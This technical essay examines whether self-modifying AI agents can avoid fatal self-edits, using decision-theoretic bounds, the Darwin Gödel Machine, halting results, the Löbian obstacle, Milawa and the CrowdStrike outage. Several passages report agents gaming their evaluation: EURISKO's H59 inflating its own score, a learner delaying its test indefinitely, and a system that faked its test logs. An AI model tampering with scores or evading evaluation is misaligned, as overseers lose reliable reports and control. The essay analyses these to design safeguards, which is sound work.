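The test is now mainly of historical interest, and it only partly supports the opposing view. It shows how a standard learning rule can overvalue a harmful self-modification. But the environment resets after every episode, and the on-policy agent learns to avoid whisky by getting drunk many times. An agent that deletes its own startup code gets no further episodes unless something else restarts it. Leike and colleagues give crashing the agent's program as an example of a fatal self-modification, but their experiment did not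 include one.

### How small errors can grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, take Everitt and colleagues' model and ask what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect. They consider four imperfections:

- An imperfect optimiser may choose an action whose expected value is up to ε below the best available.
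- A misaligned agent has a utility function that is off by at most ε at each step.
- An ignorant agent has slightly wrong beliefs about what it will observe next. (This is not Everitt and colleagues' sense of "ignorant".)
- An impatient agent discounts the future more steeply than it should.

They then ask how much value the agent can lose by step t in the worst case, measured from step t onwards. For the last three imperfections, the limit on this loss does not depend on t. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs still optimises perfectly by those beliefs, so it never installs a successor that looks worse to it. Its later versions may repeat its mistakes, but self-modification does not add to them.

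For the imperfect optimiser, the worst-case loss is the smaller of ε ÷ γ^(t−1) and 1 ÷ (1 − γ). The first quantity grows exponentially with t because γ is less than 1, and the second is the most any agent could earn.

To prove the limit, suppose the policy in use at step t loses an amount δ compared with the original policy. Seen from step 1, discounting shrinks this loss to γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent tolerates losses of up to ε at step 1, so we know only that γ^(t−1) × δ is at most ε. Dividing by γ^(t−1) gives the limit, δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1). Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent whose loss comes within a factor γ of this limit, so the exponential growth is possible in the model.

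With a discount factor of 0.9, the most that an agent can earn is 10, and the limits are as follows.

| Imperfection | Limit at step 1 | At step 21 | At step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with a tolerance of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 10 |
| Utility off by up to 0.01 per step | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

By step 45, the imperfect optimiser may have lost everything.

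An imperfect optimiser that cannot edit itself makes a fresh decision at each step, and each decision is within ε of the best. If it can edit itself, one of its errors within ε may be to install a policy that makes larger errors, and that policy may install a worse one.

A delayed fatal edit shows this. Suppose our agent, which expects 8 from continuing to work, considers an edit that lets it work for 42 more steps and then stops it permanently. The lost work is worth 0.9^42 × 8 today, or about 0.096. This is within the tolerance of 0.1, so the agent may adopt the edit. Forty-two steps later, the same loss is worth the full 8, but the agent has stopped and cannot reconsider.

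The agent can similarly accept an edit that fails only in rare cases. If an edit stops the agent only after an event with a 1% chance, the expected loss is at most 0.08, which is again within tolerance. The limit on the imperfect optimiser's loss is also an average over possible histories, so the agent can lose far more in an unlucky history.

An agent that overlooks a missing bracket belongs in the category of imperfect optimisation, because its mistake about what a candidate program will do leads it to choose a worse successor than it could have. The mistake does not count as a wrong belief, since beliefs in this model concern only how the world responds to actions, and the paper assumes that they do not depend on self-modifications. Imperfect optimisation is the only one of the four categories in which losses can grow, which is bad news for agents that edit code, because this kind of mistake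 is their most characteristic.

A constant limit can still be high. With the same discount factor, the limit for wrong beliefs exceeds 10 once the error is above about 11%, and then it guarantees nothing.

Tětek and colleagues' result concerns the worst case, and they say that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody can correct it. They also point out that the loss is small when seen from step 1, so the agent's designer might not care about it if the discount factor expressed what the designer really wanted. The loss matters when the designer cares about the long term and added discounting only to make the calculation manageable.

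### Choosing the best of many candidates

These results don't show how likely an agent is to pick a fatal edit. A simple calculation gives some idea, at least for an agent that generates many candidates and adopts the highest-scoring one.

Suppose 0.5% of candidates do not run but receive the top score because of a fault like the one in the zero-task example. Every working candidate scores lower. The agent then picks a dead candidate whenever there is at least one in the batch. Each candidate has a 99.5% chance of not being one, so for N independent candidates the chance of picking a dead one is:

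1 − 0.995^N

The chance that the agent picks a fatal edit is about 5% with 10 candidates, about 39% with 100, and about 99% with 1,000. Faulty candidates are no more common in a large batch on average, but a large batch is more likely to contain at least one, and the agent picks it because it scores highest. Smaller batches do not help if the agent keeps going. An agent that picks the best of 10 candidates in each of 100 rounds also considers 1,000 candidates, and its chance of surviving all the rounds is about 0.7%.

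This gives a reason to doubt that competence protects an agent. A more capable agent may consider more candidates, which raises N, but also write better code, which lowers p, the share of candidates that are faulty. When p is small, the risk depends almost entirely on N × p, so an agent that considers ten times as many candidates has to cut p to a tenth to keep the risk the same. I don't see a general reason to expect either number to change faster than the other.

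Independence is a strong assumption here, and it can make the risk look too high or too low. If a single fault in a code template affected every candidate in one batch out of 200 and none in the others, the risk would be 0.5% per batch at any batch size. But a search that learns from its scores will produce more candidates like those that scored well. Once it has found the fault, it may reproduce it more often, raising p above 0.5%.

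### What one real run removes

The obvious reply is to run each candidate once before adopting it and require output that only a working program could produce, such as the answer to a new task. A program with a missing bracket cannot produce that answer, even if the formula gives it a low error rate. EURISKO is a modest example of a program correcting a bad edit through experience. It once changed an AND in a heuristic's conditions to an OR so that the heuristic would apply more widely. The new version was flagged as relevant much more often but in practice never was. EURISKO detected this, deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics to avoid repeating the mistake.

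I think this reply succeeds against the simplest form of the argument. Suppose one run catches 99% of the dead candidates, leaving 0.005% of all candidates both faulty and top-scoring.

| Candidates considered | Chance of picking a dead one without a run | With a run that catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 39% |

The problem nearly disappears for an agent that considers a few dozen candidates, but an agent that considers 10,000 faces the same risk as the unchecked agent did with 100. The 99% catch rate is an invented figure, and the real rate should be close to 100% for programs that fail to start. The fatal edits that pass the check are mostly programs that start, complete the test task and fail only afterwards.

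The remaining dispute is largely about delayed and conditional failures. Those who trust a competent agent to avoid them can say that it will test for longer, vary the conditions and refuse edits it does not understand. Opponents reply that every such test is also a measure with a limited horizon, and that a wide enough search will find candidates that pass it and then fail. Tětek and colleagues' result gives this reply some support, since an edit that stops the agent after 42 steps can look almost harmless at step 1. Their worst-case analysis does not establish how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

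The reply also depends on the agent leaving the test alone. If the agent can edit the code that runs candidates and records their results, a candidate can get the top score by changing the record, much as H59 did when it added itself to the list of discoverers. A longer or more varied test would not have stopped H59, and Lenat's remedy was to put some of the code where EURISKO could not edit it.

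## The view that an outside program makes a fatal edit harmless

Engineers usually guard against a bad edit by keeping the old version. If an outside program builds each edited version of the agent as a separate copy, it can discard a copy that does not run and try again from a version that works. It then matters much less whether the agent foresees a crash, or whether an edit that causes one scores well on the agent's measure.

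Suppose one self-edit in ten is fatal, with or without a supervisor. An agent that edits its only copy has about a 0.02% chance (0.9^80) of surviving 80 edits. A supervisor that applies each of the 80 edits to a separate copy of a working version gets 72 working copies on average and discards the other eight.

### The success-story algorithm

One early design undoes bad self-edits without copying the whole agent. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that is never reset and edits its own policy as it runs. In one version, the policy is a table of probabilities from which the learner draws simple instructions such as "add", "multiply" and "jump". One instruction, IncProb, raises a probability in the table. The learner changes itself by executing IncProb, and can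 change how often it will execute IncProb in future.

The success-story algorithm decides which of these changes stay:

1. Before the learner changes part of its policy, it saves the old part on a stack, a list from which the newest entry comes off first.
2. From time to time a test runs. It finds the latest checkpoint on the stack, which records a time and the total reward up to then.
3. The test compares the reward per time step since that checkpoint with the reward per time step since the checkpoint before it, or since the start of life if there is none.
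4. If the more recent rate is higher, the changes stay and the test adds a new checkpoint. Otherwise it restores the saved parts, deletes the checkpoint and repeats the comparison one level down.

Suppose the learner has 10 units of reward at step 100, when the first test sets a checkpoint and the learner makes change A. At step 300 it has 50 units, A passes the next test, and the learner makes change B. At the following test, at step 500, it has 60 units. It has earned 10 units in the 200 steps since B, or 0.05 per step, compared with 50 units in the 400 steps since A, or 0.125 per step, so the algorithm undoes B. The algorithm then compares A's 0.125 with the lifetime average of 60 ÷ 500 = 0.12 and keeps A.

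The algorithm only narrowly keeps A, because the drop in reward after B also counts against A. If no more reward had arrived and the test had come at step 600, the algorithm would have undone both changes.

A change that leaves the learner idle earns 0 per step from then on, so the test will undo it if the learner's average reward is positive. If the average is negative, idleness is an improvement and the change stays, as Martin and colleagues' result about death would suggest.

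The experiments are good evidence that undoing edits makes reckless self-editing tolerable. In one, the learner made about 500,000 self-modifications while learning to compute increasingly difficult functions, and only about 200 were still in force at the end. In another, a simpler learner searched mazes for goals and, after each success, raised the probabilities of the instructions it had used. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 settings for the strength of this increase. The learner found all the goals at every setting with the success-story algorithm, but without it, a learner that carried its policy over to each new set of goals succeeded only at the low settings.

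None of these changes could crash the program, though, because the learner can alter only the probabilities. It cannot change the interpreter that executes its instructions, the stack or the code of the test. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) describes an earlier version of the system that checks the syntax of every instruction before executing it. A malformed instruction only ends the current run, and the next run begins at the start of the program.

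### A learner that stops calling the test

The learner cannot edit the test, but it influences when the test runs. In the 1994 version, the test runs after every instruction except while the learner is modifying itself, and an instruction named EndSelfMod switches the test back on. If the learner starts to modify itself and never executes EndSelfMod, the test does not run again.

In the 1997 version, the test waits after EndSelfMod until a certain number of non-zero rewards have arrived. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the learner can temporarily protect itself from evaluation this way. In their function-learning experiment, the number was five, and the learner received a reward only for a correct answer. If an edit leaves the learner idle, the learner gives no correct answers and never collects five rewards, so the test never runs and the edit is never undone.

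The design guards against this by setting a minimum for every probability in the table, which was 0.001 in that experiment. However the learner changes the table, it still has at least one chance in a thousand of drawing any given instruction, so it should eventually draw EndSelfMod or produce a correct answer by chance, though this can take a very long time. If a correct answer requires four draws in a row at the minimum probability, the chance is one in a trillion per attempt, and the whole experiment lasted under a billion instruction cycles.

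The learner is given this much control because rewards can arrive long after the change that produced them, and no fixed timetable suits every environment. In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (2011) counts it as a strength that the method learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. An outside clock that forced a test after, say, a million steps would close the loophole, but it would also undo some good changes whose rewards arrive later than that.

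### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed outer program decides when to test. It begins each round by choosing a parent from the archive, with a probability proportional to:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + working children)

An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 while it has no working children and 0.05 once it has nine. By then, the outer program is almost as likely to pick an agent that solves only 20% of its tasks and has no working children, which has a weight of 0.047.

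This formula counts only working children, so a broken child does not lower its parent's chances, and the outer program can try the same parent again. But a parent whose children are all broken also keeps its full weight, so the outer program may keep wasting attempts on it.

The next step is diagnosis. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, the outer program usually picks one task that the parent failed. As He points out, it picks this task at random, and some rounds use a general goal instead, such as avoiding empty answers. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log and the results of the hidden tests, then proposes one general improvement, worded like a user's feature request.

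The instructions for o1 include some precautions against fatal edits. They forbid "while True" loops, because these can leave the agent stuck. They also call for checking how helper functions work before using them, and for listing any new software packages in a file instead of installing them directly.

The parent then writes the feature into a copy of its own code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot change the host machine. The outer program tests the resulting child in stages. It first gives the child 10 tasks to check whether the child can edit code at all, then 50 more if it passes. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140 for a more accurate score.

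Testing in stages makes failed attempts cheap. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so 10 tasks would cost about $58. A child that crashes immediately costs even less because it makes no calls to a language model. A complete run of 80 attempts cost about $22,000 and took two weeks.

Finally, a working child enters the archive even if it scores below its parent, and the parent stays there too. Some ancestors of the best agent in the SWE-bench run had scored lower than their own parents. In that run, the score rose from 20% to 50% even though only about half of the attempts produced a working agent, which strongly supports the engineers' view.

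A supervisor needs only one saved working version to recover from a fatal edit. The larger archive helps when an edit leaves the agent running but takes its development in an unpromising direction. When Zhang and colleagues always chose the best-scoring agent as the parent, the system reached 30.0% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The full method averaged 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference is probably not just noise.

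### Where other systems draw the line

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets the agent edit its own code but not the outer program. Three related systems differ from it in which parts the agent can edit or how parents are chosen.

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer of Zelikman and colleagues, has a "meta-agent" that generates other agents. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the system updates the meta-agent according to a "meta-utility", a score derived from the solutions that the generated agents produce. The meta-agent is therefore both the program that makes improvements and the program being revised, and it must not be able to change how the meta-utility is calculated.

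The Self-Improving Coding Agent of Robeyns and colleagues is closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine, because a single agent both solves coding problems and edits its own codebase. It builds on its best-scoring version so far instead of sampling from all earlier versions. The agent must not be able to change the benchmark or how the best version is chosen.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system decides which versions to develop further. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search by a measure of whole *clades*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The survey describes this system and the Self-Improving Coding Agent as following the Darwin Gödel Machine's pattern, in which an editor revises the agent and an evaluator decides whether to keep the revision. So the agent must not edit the evaluator.

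A separate evaluator is protected only if the agent cannot write to the folder that holds the scoring script and the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cannot change its outer program because the designers kept that program fixed and the agents run in sandboxes.

The rule for choosing parents also affects how much harm a version that doesn't run does if it gets past the evaluator. Suppose a faulty check on new children lets one into the archive with a false score of 99%. The archive also holds ten working agents, each with a score of 30% and one working child.

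The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula gives the dead version a weight of 0.99 and the other ten versions a combined weight of about 0.60. The outer program therefore picks the dead version in about 62% of attempts, all of which fail. The dead version's weight never falls, because it never has a working child. The system keeps running, but it progresses at little more than a third of its former rate.

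A system that always builds on its best-scoring version would pick the one that does not run every time and produce nothing more. A clade measure should do better because that version has no working descendants, but only if the measure counts broken children as failures. If it leaves them out, the version keeps its false score of 99%.

Keeping old versions makes a fatal edit harmless only if the supervisor also detects that the new version does not run.

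### Agents that edit the process they run in

The engineers' argument applies only to agents that edit copies of themselves, and some agents, such as Gödel Agent, edit themselves in place. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes another, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. If such an edit stops the process, there is no unedited parent to continue the work.

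A supervisor can still restart such an agent from its files, but the restarted agent lacks anything that existed only in memory. For example, if an agent has made 40 useful patches to its running code and the 41st stops it, a restart from the original files loses all 41. Saving the agent's state before each patch would fix this. The success-story algorithm does something similar, since it edits its only policy but saves each part before changing it. Restoring those parts cannot recover the time the learner spent under a bad policy.

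Similarly, editing a copy protects the original only if the copy includes everything the edit can affect. Two versions with separate code may still share a database, an installed package or a budget for calls to a language model. A child that deletes the shared database can stop its parent as well. This is one reason to run each version in a sandbox.

How much a discarded attempt wastes also depends on what the agent edits. A copy of a code repository takes up little space, while an edit to the weights may require a training run before it can be tested. Zhang and colleagues intend their framework to allow agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this out of their experiments because training is too expensive. A supervisor could discard a ruined model just as safely as a ruined program, but the same budget would cover far fewer such attempts.

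### The supervisor's test as a measure

A supervisor that discards every version that fails its test selects for versions that pass. The test has the same role as the internal measure in the earlier examples, except that the agent cannot edit it. That difference is important because it prevents a version from raising its score by tampering with the scoring, as H59 did in EURISKO.

But a mistake in the scoring formula does the same damage whether the agent or an outside program applies it. A supervisor that used the formula from the zero-task example would also prefer a program that never starts. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this because its first check requires the child to edit code, which a program that doesn't run cannot do.

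Delayed failures are harder to exclude. A version with a 1% chance per task of damaging its own files beyond repair would get through 10 tasks undamaged about 90% of the time, 60 tasks about 55% of the time and 200 tasks about 13% of the time. Longer tests catch more of these failures, but the Darwin Gödel Machine reserves its longest test for the strongest candidates. A test that gives the agent fresh files for every task would never detect the damage.

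A version can also pass the tests without solving the tasks. Zhang and colleagues recognised this risk, since the model that proposes improvements has access to the hidden tests and could have suggested writing the answers into the agent's code. They checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this, but in a separate experiment a version of their system did fake its test logs.

### Letting the agent edit more

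Some newer designs leave less outside the agent's control. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Hyperagents and Gödel Agent among systems whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, this would mean letting the agent rewrite the diagnosis step and its instructions, including the warning about endless loops.

This need not undermine the engineers' case, because an agent can rewrite how it produces edits without affecting how a supervisor tests them. If a Hyperagent ruins the modification procedure in a copy of itself, a fixed outer program can discard the copy and return to the parent. This works only if the agent cannot edit the stored versions, the code that starts and tests new ones, or the rule for returning to the parent. All of these can stay fixed while the modification procedure is editable, but that is not guaranteed.

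The case would be much weaker if the agent could also edit the outer program. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as future work, at least for archive maintenance and the choice of parents. If an agent changed the selection rule so that it always returned a version that does not run, the system would never start a working agent again, even though every agent in the archive might be intact. There are many copies of the agent but only one selection rule, so the edit would overwrite it. To recover, the system would need another program that kept the old rule and detected that the new one had failed.

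Zhang and colleagues also suggest including a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. They propose it to preserve safety rules, but it could also restore a broken selection rule if it kept a copy of the old one. It could be quite small, like the protected meta-level that Lenat eventually gave EURISKO.

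## Whether a check can tell in advance that an edit will run

The three views first disagree about how much a check can establish before an edit takes effect. An agent that relies on foresight must reliably recognise edits that would stop it, while a supervisor doesn't need to. Part of this dispute has a mathematical answer, but people often infer too much from it.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

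A program halts if it eventually finishes. The halting problem is to write one program that can take the text of any program and correctly determine whether it halts. No such program exists, a result usually credited to Alan Turing's 1936 paper.

To see why, suppose someone has written such a program, called Checker. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, that passes its own text to Checker, then loops forever if Checker predicts it will halt and halts if Checker predicts it will run forever. Checker is wrong either way. Improving Checker doesn't help, because someone can write a new Contrary that calls the improved version.

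An agent's main loop should keep running, but each cycle of the loop should finish. No program can correctly decide in every case whether another program meets either requirement. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether a file contains the word "while", which a simple search can settle. Whether an agent can still edit its own files depends on its behaviour, so no check can decide it correctly for every agent.

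No check can always correctly determine whether an agent can edit itself, because such a check would solve the halting problem. If we insert an arbitrary program P at the start of a working agent, the agent has to run P to the end before it does anything else. It can then edit itself only if P halts, so a check that was always right about the agent would also determine whether P halts.

These results assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program that receives no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, a check could follow the program until one of these happened, but this could take too long to be practical. Even 125 kilobytes of memory, or a million bits, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits.

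### What a cautious check can do

The theorems rule out a check that gives the right answer about every program, but not a check that may answer "unknown". Such a check could still guarantee in advance that some self-edits will run. A check that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong, but it would be useless, so a check's practical value depends on how often it has to give that answer.

An agent has an easier task than Checker, which has to judge every program that anyone could write. The agent only has to find some improvements that it can verify. It can reject any edit it can't verify, including Contrary, without deciding what that edit would do. It also writes the candidates itself, so it can write them in a style that is easy to verify.

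Suppose an agent considers 1,000 candidate edits, of which 700 would run and 300 would not. A cautious check verifies 200 of the 700 and none of the 300. The agent rejects 500 working edits, perhaps including the best one, but adopts none that would stop it. In the earlier calculation about large searches, the risk rose with the number of candidates because a small share of those that would not run got through. If that share is exactly zero, the risk is zero however many candidates the agent considers. Running each candidate once reduces the share but does not eliminate it.

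A cautious check for endless loops typically looks for a quantity that can't fall below some minimum and that drops by at least 1 at every step. If it finds one, the loop must end. Take an agent that works through 10 tasks and allows 5 retries for each. At every step, either a command fails and uses up a retry, or the agent finishes or abandons the task and starts the next with 5 fresh retries. The number of retries left sometimes goes up, and the number of tasks left sometimes stays the same, so neither is suitable alone. But this combination always drops:

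6 × tasks left + retries left

The total starts at 65. A failed command lowers it by 1. Moving on to the next task lowers the first term by 6 and raises the second by at most 5, so the total again drops by at least 1. The total is 5 when no tasks are left, so the loop ends after at most 60 steps, whichever commands fail.

If the agent rewrote the loop to retry forever, no such quantity would exist and the check would reject the edit. The check would also reject a loop that waits for a server to reply, even if the server always does, because nothing in the code guarantees a reply. The agent can make that loop pass by adding a time limit to the wait. Each command in the example also needs a time limit, because the proof counts steps and assumes that every step finishes.

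Automatic tools can find such arguments for programs of a realistic size. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes one that handles program fragments of more than 20,000 lines, including nested loops and pointers, and reports experiments on device drivers. An agent's harness is of the same order of magnitude, but harnesses are often written in Python, where a program can construct and execute new code while running, which makes verification much harder.

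Although nobody can predict what the language model inside the agent will output, a proof about the harness can treat that output as arbitrary text and show that the loop finishes each cycle whatever the text contains. Such a proof would not show that the agent does anything useful in the cycle.

### What a run can and cannot settle

A question with a time limit is much easier to answer. A check can find out whether a new version starts and completes one cycle within 60 seconds on a particular machine by starting it there and waiting 60 seconds. Contrary can't make this test wrong. If it ran the 60-second test on itself, the time would be up before it could do the opposite of the result, and the test would correctly return "not finished".

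Running the new version, for however long, can't show that it will keep working and editing itself safely on all later inputs. Even a finite set of cases can be too large to test. An agent with 40 on-off settings has about 1.1 trillion combinations, and testing one per second would take about 35,000 years. A test also can't include inputs that nobody has thought of, or the edits that the new version will later make.

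A proof can cover all the combinations at once, but only for the machine its assumptions describe. Running the edit on the real machine can expose problems the assumptions left out, such as a missing package or a full disk, though only in the cases that come up. An agent that has the resources for both checks has good reason to use them.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent might extend proof to later edits by proving that its successor would adopt only safe ones, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) identified a difficulty with this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent approves successors built like itself, much as identical tiles continue a pattern.

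Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. A safe action might be one that leaves a working agent in place. The agent considers a successor that follows the same rule in the same system T but runs faster. It can't list everything the successor will do, but it knows the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To approve the successor, the agent also needs the premise that any action T proves safe is in fact safe.

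The agent has to prove the premise in T, and in general it cannot, even though it already relies on T for everything. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S itself. So T can prove that its own proofs of S are reliable only when it can prove S anyway. If T could prove this about every statement, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1.

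The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and reads "if T proves L, then S". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in T.

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T can also prove that it proves L, because it can check its own proofs. Together with L, this gives a proof of S.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
3. We assumed that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Combined with step 2, this gives "if T proves L, then S".
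4. But that is L. So T has now proved L, and by step 1 it proves S.

Despite this obstacle, the agent can still approve a change whose effects it can verify directly, such as a faster sorting routine that provably returns the same lists. An agent that cannot find a proof keeps its present program, as the Gödel machine does. Such agents will probably stop improving, which is a much milder failure than ceasing to run.

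One partial remedy is to give the successor a weaker system. If we add to T the statement that T's proofs are reliable, an agent using the enlarged system can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the enlarged system. Each approval uses up one level, so an agent that starts 100 such levels above T can approve a chain of 100 successors, and the last of them can't approve another in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give technical constructions that avoid the obstacle, but they consider the problem only partly solved. They leave open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow if it reasons with probabilities.

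Reasoning with probabilities may be a better way to avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results showing this for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

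An agent that considers T 99.9% likely to be reliable can approve a successor whose benefits outweigh the remaining 0.1% risk. This risk grows little over a long series of edits, because every edit depends on the same doubt about T. Separate doubts about each edit do add up, just as the risk grew with the number of candidates in a large search. Accepting probability instead of proof therefore removes the logical obstacle, but the agent must again keep the risk per edit very low.

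### A program that proves its replacement sound

At least one working program replaces a central part of itself only after a proof. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes Milawa, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its core, or kernel, is 1,700 lines of Lisp, and the first 800 lines define a simple proof checker that accepts only proofs written out in full detail.

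Such proofs are very long. To shorten them, Milawa has a command, *switch*, that replaces the checker with a more powerful one that can take larger steps. Before the kernel accepts the command, the user must prove what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim: whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, the formula also has a fully detailed proof that the original checker would accept. When Milawa starts up, it goes through a series of these replacements, up to a checker that its developers call Level 11.

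The Löbian obstacle does not block this, because the fidelity claim is only about what the original checker would accept and does not assume that whatever it accepts is true. Davis and Myreen prove that separately in HOL4, a different theorem prover. This resembles the remedy of using another system to justify trust in T, except that Milawa needs that outside support only once, since every later checker is verified against the original.

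Milawa also guards against endless loops. It accepts the definition of a recursive function, which is one that can call itself, only after someone proves that the function finishes on every possible input. This rule exists partly to prevent contradictions. If Milawa accepted f(x) = 1 + f(x), which never finishes, it could derive that a number equals itself plus one. Since a new checker must be a function that Milawa has accepted, Milawa can't adopt a checker that provably loops forever on some input.

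The proofs also cover the layers below the kernel. Davis and Myreen wrote a program called Jitawa to run Milawa, and verified Jitawa's 8,200 lines of machine code. Their main theorem is that the kernel will never prove a false statement when it runs on Jitawa. The theorem relies on a model of part of the processor's instruction set, so it does not cover hardware faults. It also does not cover the 200 lines of C that allocate memory before the verified code starts.

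This is impressive evidence that proof can protect a self-modifying program, but it concerns *soundness*, meaning that the program never proves anything false. A version that crashed at startup would also be sound. Ruling it out would require a further proof that the program starts and produces answers, which depends on the unverified C code and on having enough memory. The termination proofs help, but a function that has been proved to terminate can still run out of memory.

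Such proofs can also be very large. In one example, Davis and Myreen define a function that tests whether an item is in a list. The proof that this function always finishes contains about 3.4 million *conses*, the two-part cells from which Lisp builds its data. A computer generates and checks such proofs, but people still have to guide it. People also designed Milawa's series of checkers, and Milawa does not look for improvements to itself.

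The theorem prover Milawa has an interface that lets people skip steps and add false axioms while they search for a proof. This is harmless because the kernel checks the finished proof. A self-modifying agent could similarly have a language model write both an edit and a proof that the edit is safe, and have a small checker reject the edit if the proof had a gap. The agent would then rely on the checker being correct, not the model. Someone would still have to state precisely what the proof should establish, and "solves software tasks well" is much harder to state precisely than "accepts only formulas that have a proof".

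### CrowdStrike's faulty update

A check can work as designed and still approve a fatal change if it relies on a false description of the system. A software failure in July 2024 illustrates this. It involved no self-modifying agent, but many of the safeguards people propose for such agents were already in place.

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, software that watches Windows computers for attacks. Part of Falcon, called the sensor, runs inside the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike releases new sensor code only occasionally, but it frequently sends out small files of detection rules that the existing code interprets. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crashes.

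In February 2024, the company added a new type of rule to the sensor. The file that defined this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for several months, because every rule of the new type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. A program named the Content Validator had already checked both rules against the definition, which specified 21 inputs, and found them valid. But the list that a sensor read from held only 20 values. When a sensor applied the rule that used the 21st field, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

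TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, a news article about the outage, reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total. Many crashed repeatedly as they restarted. By 29 July, the number of sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule in several ways, but every test missed the same fault. The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate stress test used a rule designed to match any value. The first rules of the new type worked on customers' computers, but they gave no evidence about the 21st field because none of them used it. Microsoft's certification programme tests each new sensor with the rule files that exist at the time, so it could not have covered a rule written months later.

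The company's analysis lists six weaknesses and what it did about each.

| Weakness | CrowdStrike's change |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of fields in the definition with the number of inputs in the code | The tool that builds the sensor now makes this comparison (in use from 27 July) |
| The sensor did not check whether a value existed before reading it | The sensor now checks, and also supplies all 21 inputs (added to existing versions by an update due by 9 August) |
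| The tests used only a wildcard in the 21st field | Automated tests now try a specific match in every field |
| The Content Validator assumed 21 inputs | It now allows only a wildcard in the 21st field, with a more general check due by 19 August |
| The company did not test each new rule in the program that interprets it | It now tests every new rule |
| New rules did not go out in stages | They now go to successively larger groups of computers, and customers can control when they receive them |

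Allowing only a wildcard in the 21st field is a cautious check. It blocks some rules that would work on a repaired sensor, but it protects every sensor that still supplies only 20 values. The check inside the sensor does not have to predict which rules will cause trouble, because it runs when the list is read and the actual number of values is available.

An agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it tests its self-edits with a stand-in for a search tool, and the stand-in always returns ten results. An edit that reads the tenth result passes every test, but the agent crashes the first time the live tool returns only nine. A proof that the edit is safe would not help if it relied on the tool returning ten results. Requiring the edit to work for any number of results, including none, would catch the fault before adoption, even if nobody knew how the live tool behaved.

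## How often self-edits break the agent

Published failure rates for single edits range from under 1% to 77%. Much of this range comes from differences in what the agents could edit and what the researchers counted as a failure. The failure rate affects how reliable a check must be. Missing one fatal edit in a hundred may be acceptable for an agent whose edits rarely fail, but not for one that breaks itself with every other edit.

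### Gödel Agent's 100 trials

An early count of how often self-edits break the agent comes from Gödel Agent, a 2024 system that edits its own code in memory while it runs. Yin and colleagues wrote its main program as a function that calls itself. In each call, a language model reads the current code and chooses a series of actions, such as testing the current problem-solving method, rewriting some code or starting the next call. The agent has no spare copy, so an edit can break the function that would make the next edit.

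Yin and colleagues ran 100 optimisation trials on MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages. The agent terminated unexpectedly in 4% of the trials. Its performance dropped temporarily in 92%, and in 14% it ended up worse than it began. With only four terminations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

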